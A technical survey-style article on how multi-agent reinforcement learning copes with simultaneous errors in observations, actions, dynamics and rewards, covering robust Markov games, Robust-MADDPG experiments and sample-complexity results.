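# Robustness of multi-agent reinforcement learning to simultaneous uncertainty in actions, states and rewards

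## Multi-agent learning and where uncertainty enters

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Liu and Tang, 2023) surveys uses that include traffic lights, self-driving cars and unmanned aircraft. Engineers usually train the agents in a simulator, where every observation is exact, every command takes effect as issued, and the reward measures what its designer intended. Outside the simulator, sensors drift, motors slip, and the reward may miss part of what the designer intended.

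Robustness is the degree to which learned behaviour still works under such errors. Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL Using Curriculum Learning* that earlier research had mostly treated one source of error at a time, though a real machine can have a bad sensor and a weak motor at the same time. They call the combined case "multi-modal"; a plainer name is simultaneous uncertainty. Protection against one error may not help when two occur together, and the answer may differ between cooperating agents and opponents.

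### The Markov game

Researchers state the problem in terms of the Markov game, which game theorists know as the stochastic game. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Littman with carrying decision models for a single agent over to several in this form. A Markov game consists of

$$\langle \mathcal{N},\ \mathcal{S},\ \{\mathcal{A}^i\},\ P,\ \{R^i\},\ \gamma \rangle$$

where

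- $\mathcal{N} = \{1,\dots,N\}$ is the set of agents;
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, each a full description of the environment at one moment;
- $\mathcal{A}^i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$, and one action from each agent makes up the joint action $a = (a^1,\dots,a^N)$;
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the dynamics, is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$;
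- $R^i(s,a)$ is the reward to agent $i$;
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) uses $\gamma = 0.95$, so a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36% of the same reward now. With a single agent, the model reduces to the Markov decision process of ordinary reinforcement learning.

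A policy $\pi^i$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what agent $i$ observes into an action or into probabilities over actions. The joint policy $\pi$ collects all of them, and $\pi^{-i}$ stands for everybody's policy except agent $i$'s. An agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, and its value is the return it can expect from a given starting state:

$$V^i_{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R^i(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\right]$$

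The subscript is the joint policy. An agent's value depends on what all the others do, so "the best policy for agent $i$" means nothing until somebody fixes the rest. The usual way out is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy $\pi_*$ from which no agent gains by deviating alone:

$$V^i_{\pi_*}(s) = \max_{\pi^i}\ V^i_{(\pi^i,\,\pi_*^{-i})}(s)$$

This must hold for every agent in every state. The maximum is over all policies agent $i$ could adopt while the other agents keep theirs fixed.

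Fink proved in 1964 that every discounted stochastic game has at least one equilibrium in stationary strategies, which are policies that depend only on the current state (*Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2020). Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) state the result for finite state and action sets in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and add that the equilibrium may not be unique.

One weakness of Nash equilibrium is that a game can have several, some much worse than others. Suppose two agents earn 10 each if both go left, 1 each if both go right, and nothing otherwise. Both going right is an equilibrium because neither gains by switching alone, even though each would earn ten times as much if both went left. Zhang and colleagues also report doubts about equilibrium as a goal for learning, because it assumes that agents reason perfectly about one another and because some algorithms never converge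 to a stationary equilibrium when the agents' rewards are neither identical nor zero-sum. The robust Nash equilibrium applies the same no-deviation test to worst-case returns, so it has the same weaknesses.

### What the agents cannot see

The definitions above give every agent the full state. Real agents mostly have a partial view, so agent $i$ receives an observation $o^i$ instead of $s$. When the agents also share one reward, the model becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, explains that this setting is much harder because a single observation no longer determines the state. An agent therefore generally does better if it remembers its past observations and actions. A policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one with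 a memory.

But memory greatly increases the number of possible policies. By Amato's rough count, an agent with $|\mathcal{A}^i|$ actions and $|\mathcal{O}^i|$ possible observations has $|\mathcal{A}^i|^{|\mathcal{O}^i|^{H}}$ deterministic policies over $H$ steps. With two actions, two observations and three steps, one agent has 256 policies and a team of three has about 17 million combinations. At five steps, a single agent has over four billion. Solving a finite Markov decision process over a fixed number of steps takes time polynomial in its size, while solving a Dec-POMDP takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case.

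Sensor noise makes a fully observed game partially observed. If the noise comes from a fixed distribution, the noisy reading is an observation in the Dec-POMDP sense. Memory should then help, because several noisy readings of a stationary landmark locate it better than one. Lowe and colleagues ran their experiments with policies that had no memory, so the policies could not use earlier readings to correct a bad one.

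### Learning while the others learn

A further complication has nothing to do with faulty equipment. Take agent $i$ and hold its action fixed. What happens next depends on the others too, so the dynamics as agent $i$ meets them are

$$P^i(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i})$$

The true dynamics $P$ are fixed, but $P^i$ changes throughout training because its sum includes $\pi^{-i}$, which the other agents keep updating. This non-stationarity violates an assumption behind the convergence proofs for single-agent algorithms. It also undermines experience replay, a common method for stabilising learning, because the stored experience came from partners who now behave differently.

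Non-stationarity is always present, but its effect in practice varies and is sometimes tolerable. In a task designed by Lowe and colleagues, a speaker must tell a listener which of three coloured landmarks to visit. The listener reached the right landmark 32.0% of the time when each agent learned on its own with DDPG, a standard single-agent method, and 84.0% of the time when the learning took all agents' actions into account. By contrast, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found that agents learning from only local information performed nearly as well as agents trained with centralised information on most maps of a StarCraft combat benchmark.

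Disturbances enter through the same sum. If a partner's sensor fails or its motor slips, its effective policy changes, and agent $i$ cannot directly tell whether the partner has a fault or is still learning.

### Training together, acting apart

The usual remedy for non-stationarity is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a simulator can supply information such as the true state and all agents' observations and actions. In deployment, each agent acts only on its own observations. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined the approach, and he includes in it any use of information during training that is unavailable during execution. Robustness studies repeatedly use a few algorithms of this kind.

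Lowe and colleagues introduced MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which gives each agent a centralised critic and a policy network that takes only that agent's observation as input. The critic uses information about all agents to estimate $Q^i$, the agent's expected return after a given joint action. Because each agent has its own critic, the agents can have conflicting rewards. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that newer methods have largely displaced MADDPG but kept its centralised critic.

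Proximal policy optimisation is a single-agent algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. MAPPO applies it to teams with a shared reward. Its value network can take global information as input because that network is used only during training. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO matched more elaborate methods on most benchmarks. In a StarCraft battle of 27 units against 30, its median win rate was 93.8%, compared with 39.1% for QMIX.

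*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan et al., 2020) describes QMIX, which learns a value for each agent's own actions and combines these values in a "mixing" network. The mixing weights cannot be negative, so the team value never falls when an individual value rises. Each agent can therefore pick its own highest-valued action, and together these choices maximize the network's estimated team value. Amato warns that QMIX should fail where one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment.

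A centralised critic addresses non-stationarity by taking the joint action of all agents as input. The next-state distribution $P(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^N)$ then stays the same even when the agents' policies change. But if the critic records the action an agent chose while the environment carries out a different one, the recorded joint action determines this distribution only as long as the disturbance follows a constant rule. An attacker that adapts during training would make the environment non-stationary for the critic again.

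At deployment, each agent uses its own network to map observations to actions, without the critic or mixing network used in training. Any robustness the team learned must therefore be in these individual networks.

### Three small tasks

Lowe and colleagues ran their experiments in a "particle world", a flat plane on which agents move among landmarks. Agrawal and colleagues used three of its tasks to study simultaneous uncertainty. These tasks also illustrate the main types of game.

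In **cooperative navigation**, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. They share a reward that rises as the agent nearest each landmark gets closer to it, and they lose reward for collisions. Nobody assigns the landmarks, so the agents must decide who goes where from one another's positions. Agrawal and colleagues count an episode as a success when the agents occupy all the landmarks. A game is *cooperative* when all agents have the same reward function, $R^1 = \dots = R^N$. The best joint policy is then a Nash equilibrium, but a poor equilibrium may also exist, as in the left-and-right example above.

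**Keep-away** has one agent and one adversary. The agent observes which landmark is the target and earns reward by reaching it. The adversary earns reward by keeping the agent away, if necessary by pushing it, and has to infer the target from the agent's movements. Agrawal and colleagues give the task two landmarks in their main text but one in their appendix, and with only one, the adversary would have nothing to infer. A game is strictly *competitive* when the rewards sum to zero, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. Keep-away is competitive in a looser sense, because the adversary also earns reward for its own closeness to the landmark and the two rewards need not cancel.

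**Physical deception** has two allies, one adversary and two landmarks, and again only the allies' observations show which landmark is the target. One ally has to reach the target, and the allies lose reward when the adversary gets close to it. Their best plan is to cover both landmarks so that their positions don't reveal the target. In Lowe and colleagues' tests, allies trained with MADDPG did this about 94% of the time. The game is *mixed* because the allies cooperate with each other while competing against the adversary.

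The same error has different effects in each task. In cooperative navigation, an agent that misjudges a teammate's position may collide with it or head for a landmark that is already taken. In physical deception, an ally that drifts off the decoy landmark reveals the target, even if the other ally performs perfectly. In keep-away, erratic movement slows the agent down but might also make its destination harder to predict. A tolerance measured on one of these tasks may therefore not hold on another.

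### One time step, and where it can go wrong

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, offer the clearest map of the possible errors. Their Robust-Gymnasium is a test suite of over sixty control tasks, twelve of them multi-agent. It rests on what they call a disrupted Markov decision process, an ordinary decision process with extra modules ("disruptors") at the places where something can go wrong. They spell it out for one agent. With an index $i$ for each of several agents, and a tilde over anything disturbed, a step runs like this:

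1. **Observation.** The environment is in state $s_t$. The observation module passes agent $i$ a reading $\tilde{s}^i_t = D_s(s_t)$. This is state uncertainty: the reading is wrong and the true state stays as it was.
2. **Chosen action.** The policy picks $a^i_t \sim \pi^i(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}^i_t)$. Nothing need be faulty here. The choice may be right for the reading and wrong for the world.
3. **Executed action.** The action module turns the choice into $\tilde{a}^i_t = D_a(a^i_t)$, as when a motor delivers less force than the controller asked for. This is action uncertainty.
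4. **Dynamics.** The environment moves to $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, \tilde{a}_t)$, where $P$ may differ from the dynamics $P^0$ of the simulator because the robot is heavier, say, or the wind is blowing. This is dynamics uncertainty.
5. **Reward.** The environment produces the true reward $r^i$, and the learner receives $\tilde{r}^i = D_r(r^i)$. This is reward uncertainty.

The modules can act at every step, once per episode or at irregular intervals.

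Errors in observations and errors in actions can produce the same bad move in different ways. An observation error passes through the policy, which may filter it out or magnify it, while an action error occurs after the policy has chosen an action. If agent 1 in cooperative navigation slips to the left, it can observe its new position at the next step and steer back, but if that observation is also wrong, it may steer in the wrong direction. This is probably the simplest reason to suspect that the two errors together can do more harm than one would expect from testing each separately.

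"Reward uncertainty" covers two easily confused situations. The module in step 5 corrupts the reward signal but leaves the task unchanged. Gu and colleagues also let the environment and its reward function change, which gives the agents a different task.

### Random noise and worst-case disturbance

Each of these modules can run in more than one mode, and the most important distinction is between random noise and a worst-case disturbance. Noise is drawn from a fixed distribution, regardless of what it affects. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, draw each disturbed value from a normal distribution centered on the true value and truncated at two standard deviations. The standard deviation is $\epsilon$ for rewards, $\mu$ for observations and $\nu$ for actions.

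A worst-case disturbance is whichever value does the most harm within a set limit. The limit defines the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, and an agent that wants a guarantee looks for

$$\max_{\pi^i}\ \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}}\ V^i_{\pi,u}(s)$$

where $u$ is the disturbance. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard reading of this formula: the uncertainty becomes a fictitious opponent in a zero-sum game, always working against the agent. Robust-Gymnasium lets any algorithm play that opponent. In one mode a large language model does it, taking in the task, the current state and the reward and returning a false state.

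Random noise and deliberate attacks differ most when several variables are uncertain. Suppose an agent's observation is badly wrong in 5% of steps and its action is badly wrong in another, independent 5%. Both are then wrong together in 0.25% of steps. An attacker who corrupts observations and actions at the same rates can make the errors coincide every time, and can save them for the moment when two agents pass close to each other. A policy that copes with random noise may therefore fail under attack, even when the errors stay within the same range. Conversely, a policy built for the worst case may give up a good deal of ordinary performance to guard against a coincidence that never happens.

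### What reaches a deployed team

Reward errors affect a policy only while it is learning. Once trained, a policy with fixed weights chooses actions from observations, not rewards, so later reward errors don't affect it. Agrawal and colleagues therefore report reward uncertainty through training curves and remove the reward noise when they evaluate the finished policy. A system that keeps learning after deployment would still be vulnerable to reward errors.

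During training, reward noise centred on the true reward does not change any policy's expected return, so the best policy stays the same. The noise does make learning slower and less reliable, adding to the high variance that policy-gradient methods already have with many agents. Systematic reward error is worse, because more data will not average it out and the agents may become very good at a task other than the intended one. Observation, action and dynamics errors can occur in training, deployment or both, and a robustness score means little unless the reader knows which.

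Then there is the size of the team. Suppose each agent makes a serious error with probability 5% in some period, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of three agents errs is

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14$$

or about 14%. For ten agents it is 40%, and for the 27 units of the StarCraft battle about 75%. In cooperative navigation one stray agent leaves a landmark uncovered, so 14% is roughly the team's risk if nobody can step in. Physical deception has some slack on one side. Only one ally need reach the target, and both go wrong together only 0.25% of the time. But the deception itself needs both allies in place, and for that the chance of failure is nearly 10%.

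Assuming that agents err independently is optimistic. Agents of the same type often share one set of network weights, as they did in most of Yu and colleagues' experiments, because sharing speeds up learning. A reading that causes one such agent to err will then cause the same error in any other that receives it. If errors always affected the whole team at once, the chance of at least one error in a team of three would fall from 14% back to 5%, but no teammate would be able to compensate.

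## Uncertain rewards and dynamics: the robust Markov game

The Markov game with uncertain rewards and dynamics comes from operations research. In *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control*, Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011) gave the players only a range for the payoffs and transition probabilities, and asked whether an equilibrium still exists when everyone plans for the worst case. Zhang, Sun and colleagues applied the model to learning agents in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2020). They were motivated by autonomous car racing, where policies trained in a simulator often did badly on real cars.

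### The worst model as an opponent

A robust Markov game keeps the agents, states, actions and discount factor of an ordinary one. In place of a single reward function, agent $i$ has in each state $s$ a set $\mathcal{R}^i_s$ of possible reward tables, each listing one reward per joint action. In place of one set of dynamics there is a set $\mathcal{P}_s$ of possible transition probabilities. Nobody assigns probabilities to the members of these sets. If the other agents play $\pi_*^{-i}$, agent $i$'s robust value satisfies

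$$\bar V^i_*(s) = \max_{\pi^i(\cdot \mid s)}\ \min_{\bar R^i_s \in \mathcal{R}^i_s,\ \bar P_s \in \mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_{a} \pi^i(a^i \mid s) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi^j_*(a^j \mid s) \left( \bar R^i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\, \bar V^i_*(s') \right)$$

The bracket is the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The sum averages this over the joint actions the policies may produce. The minimum selects the reward table and dynamics that minimize this average, and the maximum selects agent $i$'s best response. Because $\bar V^i_*$ appears on both sides, the worst case applies again at every later step.

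A robust Nash equilibrium is a joint policy $\pi_*$ in which every agent's policy attains this maximum in every state. If each set contains only one model, the definition reduces to the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

Zhang and colleagues call the fictitious opponent that performs the minimization "nature". Nature knows the agents' policies but not which actions they will draw, and it makes a new choice in each state. It also plays a separate game against each agent, so the agents' worst cases may be incompatible. For example, two robots approaching a door from opposite sides may each plan for a headwind, though the wind can't blow both ways at once. In a team with one reward and one uncertainty set, the agents at equilibrium face the same worst case. Opponents generally face different ones, so the robust version of a zero-sum game is usually no longer zero-sum.

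A robust Nash equilibrium exists if the states and actions are finite and the uncertainty sets are compact (closed and bounded). Zhang and colleagues obtain this result almost directly from a theorem of Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall. It allows rewards and dynamics to be uncertain at the same time, but their main algorithms handle only uncertain rewards, with an extension to uncertain dynamics in the appendix.

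Finding the equilibrium is harder than knowing that it exists. With a known model, one can apply the equation above repeatedly, starting from any guess. Without one, Zhang and colleagues propose a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each joint action from experience. At each step the algorithm computes an equilibrium of the current estimates, nature's choices included, and moves the latest estimate towards the reward plus the discounted equilibrium value of the next state. They prove convergence for two agents under three conditions:

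- The agents visit every state and every action infinitely often.
- The learning rates shrink, but slowly enough: their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.
- In every one-step game that arises during learning, the equilibrium is either the best outcome for both agents or one where an agent gains when the other deviates.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. In the left-and-right game of the previous section, "both left" meets it because it is the best outcome for both agents. "Both right" fails because it gives lower rewards than "both left" and an agent loses when its partner deviates. The condition must also hold for every intermediate estimate, which is hard to check in advance. Zhang and colleagues call the assumptions restrictive and the result a proof of concept.

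### What a reward error can and cannot change

Suppose every reward may be wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the same $\epsilon$ in every state and for every joint action. Probabilities are never negative, so nature does the most damage by choosing $R^i(s,a) - \epsilon$ everywhere. For any joint policy $\pi$ the worst-case value is then

$$\bar V^i_\pi(s) = V^i_\pi(s) - \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \epsilon = V^i_\pi(s) - \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

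With $\gamma = 0.95$ every policy loses $20\epsilon$. Since all policies lose the same amount, each agent ranks its options as before and the equilibria stay where they were. Planning for the worst case accomplishes nothing here except a gloomier forecast. (The argument does need runs whose length doesn't depend on behaviour. If agents can end an episode early, a constant deduction per step gives them a reason to do so.)

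Lowering every state's value by the same constant doesn't change which transitions are worst. Adding uniform reward uncertainty to uncertain dynamics therefore lowers the worst-case value by exactly another $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and a policy that is robust to the dynamics alone is robust to both. This no longer holds when the reward error varies between states, because the worst-case transitions can then lead the agents towards the states where the error is largest.

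Uneven bounds can change the equilibrium even in a single state. Suppose that in the left-and-right game the reward of 10 for "both left" is uncertain by 12, while the other rewards are exact. The worst-case reward for "both left" is then $-2$, so an agent does better by deviating and getting 0, and "both right", with its reward of 1, becomes the only robust equilibrium. The shape of the uncertainty set also matters. If the squared reward errors in a state can sum to at most $\epsilon^2$ across the joint actions, the worst-case errors are largest for the joint actions the agents are most likely to play. Randomising therefore reduces the worst-case loss in expected reward, from $\epsilon$ for agents who always play the same joint action to $\epsilon/2$ for agents who play four joint actions with equal probability.

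Random noise works differently. As the previous section noted, zero-mean noise leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, but it makes individual returns vary more. If the noise has standard deviation $\epsilon$ and is independent from step to step, the variance it adds is

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{2t} \epsilon^2 = \frac{\epsilon^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

With $\epsilon = 9$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, this variance is about 831, which gives a standard deviation of about 29. Reward noise alone means that measuring the average return of one fixed policy with a standard error of 1 would take about 830 runs. A learner has to compare many policies that keep changing, so it may never find the best one.

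By contrast, a persistent reward bias of up to $\epsilon$ per step can shift each policy's value by up to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in either direction. At $\gamma = 0.95$ this shift is $20\epsilon$, so the ranking of two policies may reverse if their true values differ by less than $40\epsilon$.

Reversed rewards are an extreme form of bias, and the damage depends on how often the reversal happens. If each reward changes sign with probability $q$, independently of everything else, the expected reward is $(1-2q)R$. Below one half, the agents see a weaker version of the right task. At one half the signal vanishes, and above it they learn the opposite task. (A later section takes up experiments that flip rewards.)

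A reversal that hits only one agent can turn cooperation into conflict. Flip the second agent's rewards in the left-and-right game, and the first agent wants to match its partner while the second wants to avoid a match. In the only equilibrium each goes left with probability $1/11$. The true reward then averages

$$10 \cdot \frac{1}{121} + 1 \cdot \frac{100}{121} \approx 0.91$$

where the team could have had 10.

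### Robust-MADDPG and its experiments

For larger problems Zhang and colleagues turned nature into a neural network. Their algorithm, Robust-MADDPG, is MADDPG with one addition: each agent also gets a nature network, which takes in the state and gives out a reward for each joint action. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents act, and a replay buffer stores the state, the joint action, the noisy rewards $\bar r$ and the next state.
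2. The critic learns from a target that contains the nature network's reward instead of the stored one, plus the discounted value of the next state.
3. Each policy network changes in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.
4. The nature network lowers its rewards, subject to a penalty $\eta\,(\text{output} - \bar r)^2$ for straying from the observed ones.

Without the penalty, nature could keep lowering the rewards indefinitely. Weights $\eta$ of 0.001 or 0.01 were too small to prevent this. Values between 0.1 and 1 generally worked, though the best choice depended on the task.

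The tests used the three particle tasks already described and a fourth, predator-prey, in which three slow predators chase one faster prey around two obstacles. The rewards had truncated Gaussian noise centred on the true value. The noise level $\lambda$ ranged from 0 to 9 in cooperative navigation and from 0 to 3 in the other tasks. The baselines were ordinary MADDPG and, in two tasks, M3DDPG, a variant that trains each agent against worst-case changes in the other agents' policies.

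In cooperative navigation, all three methods reached a success rate of almost 1 without noise. At high noise levels, MADDPG and M3DDPG struggled to learn to cover all the landmarks, while Robust-MADDPG succeeded far more often.

The results for Keep-away were less favorable. The table shows how many steps per episode the agent spent on its target, always against an adversary trained with Robust-MADDPG.

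| Agent trained with | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 16.8 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| M3DDPG | 16.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Robust-MADDPG | 5.2 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 5.3 |

At $\lambda = 3$ the robust agent held the target about four times as long as its rivals, but with exact rewards it held the target less than a third as long. It also did better with a little noise than with none. No theory of robustness predicts this, and it suggests that training was unstable. The 95% intervals are wide (about ±2.6 steps for the robust agent at $\lambda = 3$) and may still understate the uncertainty, because the 25 pairings behind each figure come from only five trained agents and five trained adversaries.

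In physical deception, against the robust adversary at $\lambda = 3$, robust allies reached the target in 73% of episodes and ordinary allies in 61%. The robust allies also stayed closer to the decoy landmark. But at every noise level, the adversary found the target more often against robust allies than against ordinary ones. The gap was widest at $\lambda = 2$, where the rates were 72% and 53%. The allies lose reward when the adversary finds the target, so their gain in reaching it overstates how much better they played. In predator-prey, the robust method did better on both sides at every level, even without noise, but the differences were small relative to their intervals.

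What produced the gains? The theory concerns the worst case, while the experiments used random noise around the true reward, which leaves the best policy alone. The nature network's training rule offers a likely answer. If one reads the rule as the minimisation of a single loss over a batch of $B$ samples, and the network can fit each state and joint action separately, its output settles at

$$\text{average observed reward} - \frac{1}{2\eta B}$$

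Because the deduction is the same everywhere, it changes no equilibrium. The average that remains is far less noisy than the individual rewards that MADDPG feeds to its critic, so Robust-MADDPG probably helped mainly by smoothing the reward signal. Zhang and colleagues make a similar conjecture, that without noise the nature network in predator-prey simply fits the reward function. They didn't include the natural control, a learned reward model with no adversary.

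Their results therefore support a claim about learning under reward noise. The experiments did not include uncertain dynamics or deliberately chosen reward errors, but Agrawal and colleagues later used the method as a baseline for uncertainties beyond reward noise.

### A small error in a fishing game

*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-player example of how sensitive an ordinary equilibrium can be. In each round, a fisherman chooses between legal and illegal fishing, and an officer chooses whether to patrol. The state is the number of times the fisherman has been punished, and at 100 he loses his licence. Each time he fishes illegally, he is punished with probability $p$.

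Legal fishing costs the fisherman 1 per round. Illegal fishing costs him 20 if he is punished and nothing otherwise, so on average it costs $20p$. The two are equal at $p = 0.05$. The officer gets 1 for staying at home whatever the fisherman does. A patrol earns him 0 against legal fishing and an average of $3 - 2p$ against illegal fishing. (The payoffs are a little odd, since patrols don't affect the chance of punishment.)

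An error of 0.002 in $p$ is enough to change the outcome of the game. In city A, where $p = 0.049$, illegal fishing lowers the fisherman's payoff by 0.98 per round. He breaks the law, the officer patrols, and the fisherman loses his licence after about 2,000 rounds. In city B, where $p = 0.051$, illegal fishing would lower his payoff by 1.02 per round, so he obeys the law. The officer stays at home, and nobody is ever punished.

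Shi and colleagues then let each player allow for an error of 0.005 in $p$. The fisherman plans for a cost of 1.08 in city A and 1.12 in city B, so he fishes legally in both cities, and the robust equilibrium is the same.

That improves consistency, but it only moves the jump. A robust fisherman still turns to illegal fishing once $20(p + 0.005)$ falls below 1, which happens when his estimate of $p$ falls below 0.045. Two cities with estimates of 0.0449 and 0.0451 would diverge just as sharply as A and B did. Robustness also lowers the officer's expected payoff in city A from about 2.9 per round to 1.

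Shi and colleagues show that only the effect of the parameter $p$ on the payoffs matters here, even though $p$ affects both the payoffs and the transitions. The expected payoffs are the same in every state, even after the licence is gone, so a player's prospects don't depend on how fast the punishments accumulate. They also point out that the example is outside the class of games covered by their main theorems, which deal with uncertain transitions.

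### Why the data can grow exponentially

Those theorems ask how many samples agents need to find a robust equilibrium. Shi and colleagues measure model error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. Agent $i$ guards against all dynamics within distance $\sigma_i$ of the nominal model, and the error may take a different form for each state and joint action. Their algorithm estimates the nominal dynamics from samples, then works backwards from the last step, computing a worst case and an equilibrium at each one. Up to constants and logarithms, it needs

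$$\frac{S H^3 \prod_{i} A_i}{\kappa^2}\, \min\left\{H,\ \frac{1}{\min_i \sigma_i}\right\}$$

samples, where $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, $A_i$ the number of actions open to agent $i$, and $\kappa$ the amount an agent might still gain by deviating.

The product $\prod_i A_i$ is the number of joint actions. With five actions each, three agents have 125 joint actions and ten agents have about 9.8 million. Each added agent multiplies the data needed by five. The algorithm needs separate samples for every joint action because each may have its own worst case. Finding that worst case requires estimating the whole distribution over next states.

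Shi and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least as many samples as the same formula gives with $\max_i A_i$ in place of the product. Their method is therefore near-optimal in $S$, $H$, $\kappa$ and the $\sigma_i$, as they claim, but a gap remains in the number of agents. In the ten-agent example, $\max_i A_i$ is 5 and the product is 9.8 million.

A larger uncertainty set can reduce the number of samples needed for learning. With $H = 100$ and $\sigma_i = 0.1$ for every agent, the last factor is 10, where the best comparable method for ordinary Markov games has 100. Nature can divert a tenth of the probability to the worst state at every step, which makes a good starting position worth less. The values of different states therefore lie closer together and take fewer samples to estimate. However, the worst-case value that the agents learn to secure is also lower.

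All this assumes a simulator that can produce samples from any state and joint action. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, drop the simulator and let the agents learn only by acting. They measure regret, the sum over $K$ episodes of the most that any agent could have gained by deviating.

They first show that, with total variation sets, in some games every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to $K$, so the agents never learn. This happens because the worst-case dynamics can reach states that the nominal dynamics cannot. For example, a robot that never falls over in training collects no data on how to get up. Even in games without such states, the regret can be at least of the order of $\sqrt{K \prod_i A_i}$, so exponential dependence on the number of agents is sometimes unavoidable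 when agents learn online.

Their algorithm, MORNAVI, estimates the worst-case value of each joint action and adds a bonus to those the agents have rarely tried, so that the agents explore them. When uncertainty is measured by total variation, it needs as many samples as the simulator-based method of Shi and colleagues, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The guarantee requires "failure states" that give zero reward and that the agents can never leave. This assumption removes the problem of failures that the agents never see in training.

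A second version measures model error by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is infinite for any model that allows a transition with zero probability under the nominal model. This version needs no failure states, but its bound contains the factor $e^{2H^2}$, which is roughly $10^{87}$ for a ten-step episode. Farhat and colleagues reply that this factor can be replaced by one that depends on the smallest nonzero transition probability and stays manageable for moderate horizons.

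Several results replace the product $\prod_i A_i$ with something like the sum $\sum_i A_i$, which is 50 in the ten-agent example, but each relies on an extra assumption, as Farhat and colleagues explain. Jiao and Li (2024) use contamination sets, in which an arbitrary model takes over with a small fixed probability. Ma and others (2023) assume an oracle that supplies accurate worst-case values. They also require a radius no larger than the smallest nonzero transition probability divided by $H$. If that probability is 0.01 and $H$ is 100, the permitted error is 0.0001, which provides hardly any robustness.

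A 2025 paper by Shi and others defines the uncertainty set so that one agent's local information is enough to estimate the dynamics. Its bound has the sum instead of the product, but it also has $H^6/\kappa^4$ where the earlier bound has $H^3/\kappa^2$. With $H = 10$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the new bound is about half the earlier one for ten agents, but about 12,000 times as high for three. These upper bounds leave out constants, so they are a poor guide to how much data the methods need in practice, but they suggest that the newer approach has an advantage only for large groups. Farhat and colleagues consider it an open question whether any method can avoid the product for general uncertainty sets.

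Solving these games requires computation as well as data. Computing a Nash equilibrium is hard even for two players with known payoffs, unless the game is zero-sum, and adding robustness usually makes a zero-sum game no longer zero-sum. Both groups therefore also prove their results for correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal may coordinate the players. Computing these takes only polynomial time.

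### Robust teams that act apart

Cooperative teams can avoid searching through all joint actions by using QMIX or similar methods, in which each agent picks its own highest-valued action. In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) ask whether this still works when the dynamics are uncertain.

Giving each agent its own worst case, as in single-agent robust learning, can fail. Suppose the team's value is the sum of two agents' values, and the dynamics may follow model A or model B. Agent 1 chooses between $x$ and $y$, and agent 2's choice makes no difference.

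| | Agent 1, action $x$ | Agent 1, action $y$ | Agent 2 | Team, $x$ | Team, $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Model B | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Worst case | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Agent 1's own worst case is 0 under $x$ and 2 under $y$, so it picks $y$ to guard against model A. But the team does well in model A anyway, and its worst case is 4 under $x$ and 3 under $y$, so agent 1 should have picked $x$.

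Qu and colleagues solve this by making every agent use the model that is worst for the team at the team's robust best action. Here that is model B, under which agent 1 prefers $x$. They prove that the individual choices then agree with the robust joint choice if the ordinary factorisation works under every model in the set and the error can vary separately for each history and joint action. The agreement holds for QMIX and two related methods, VDN and QTRAN. Training needs only the shared team reward, and each agent still acts on its own observations.

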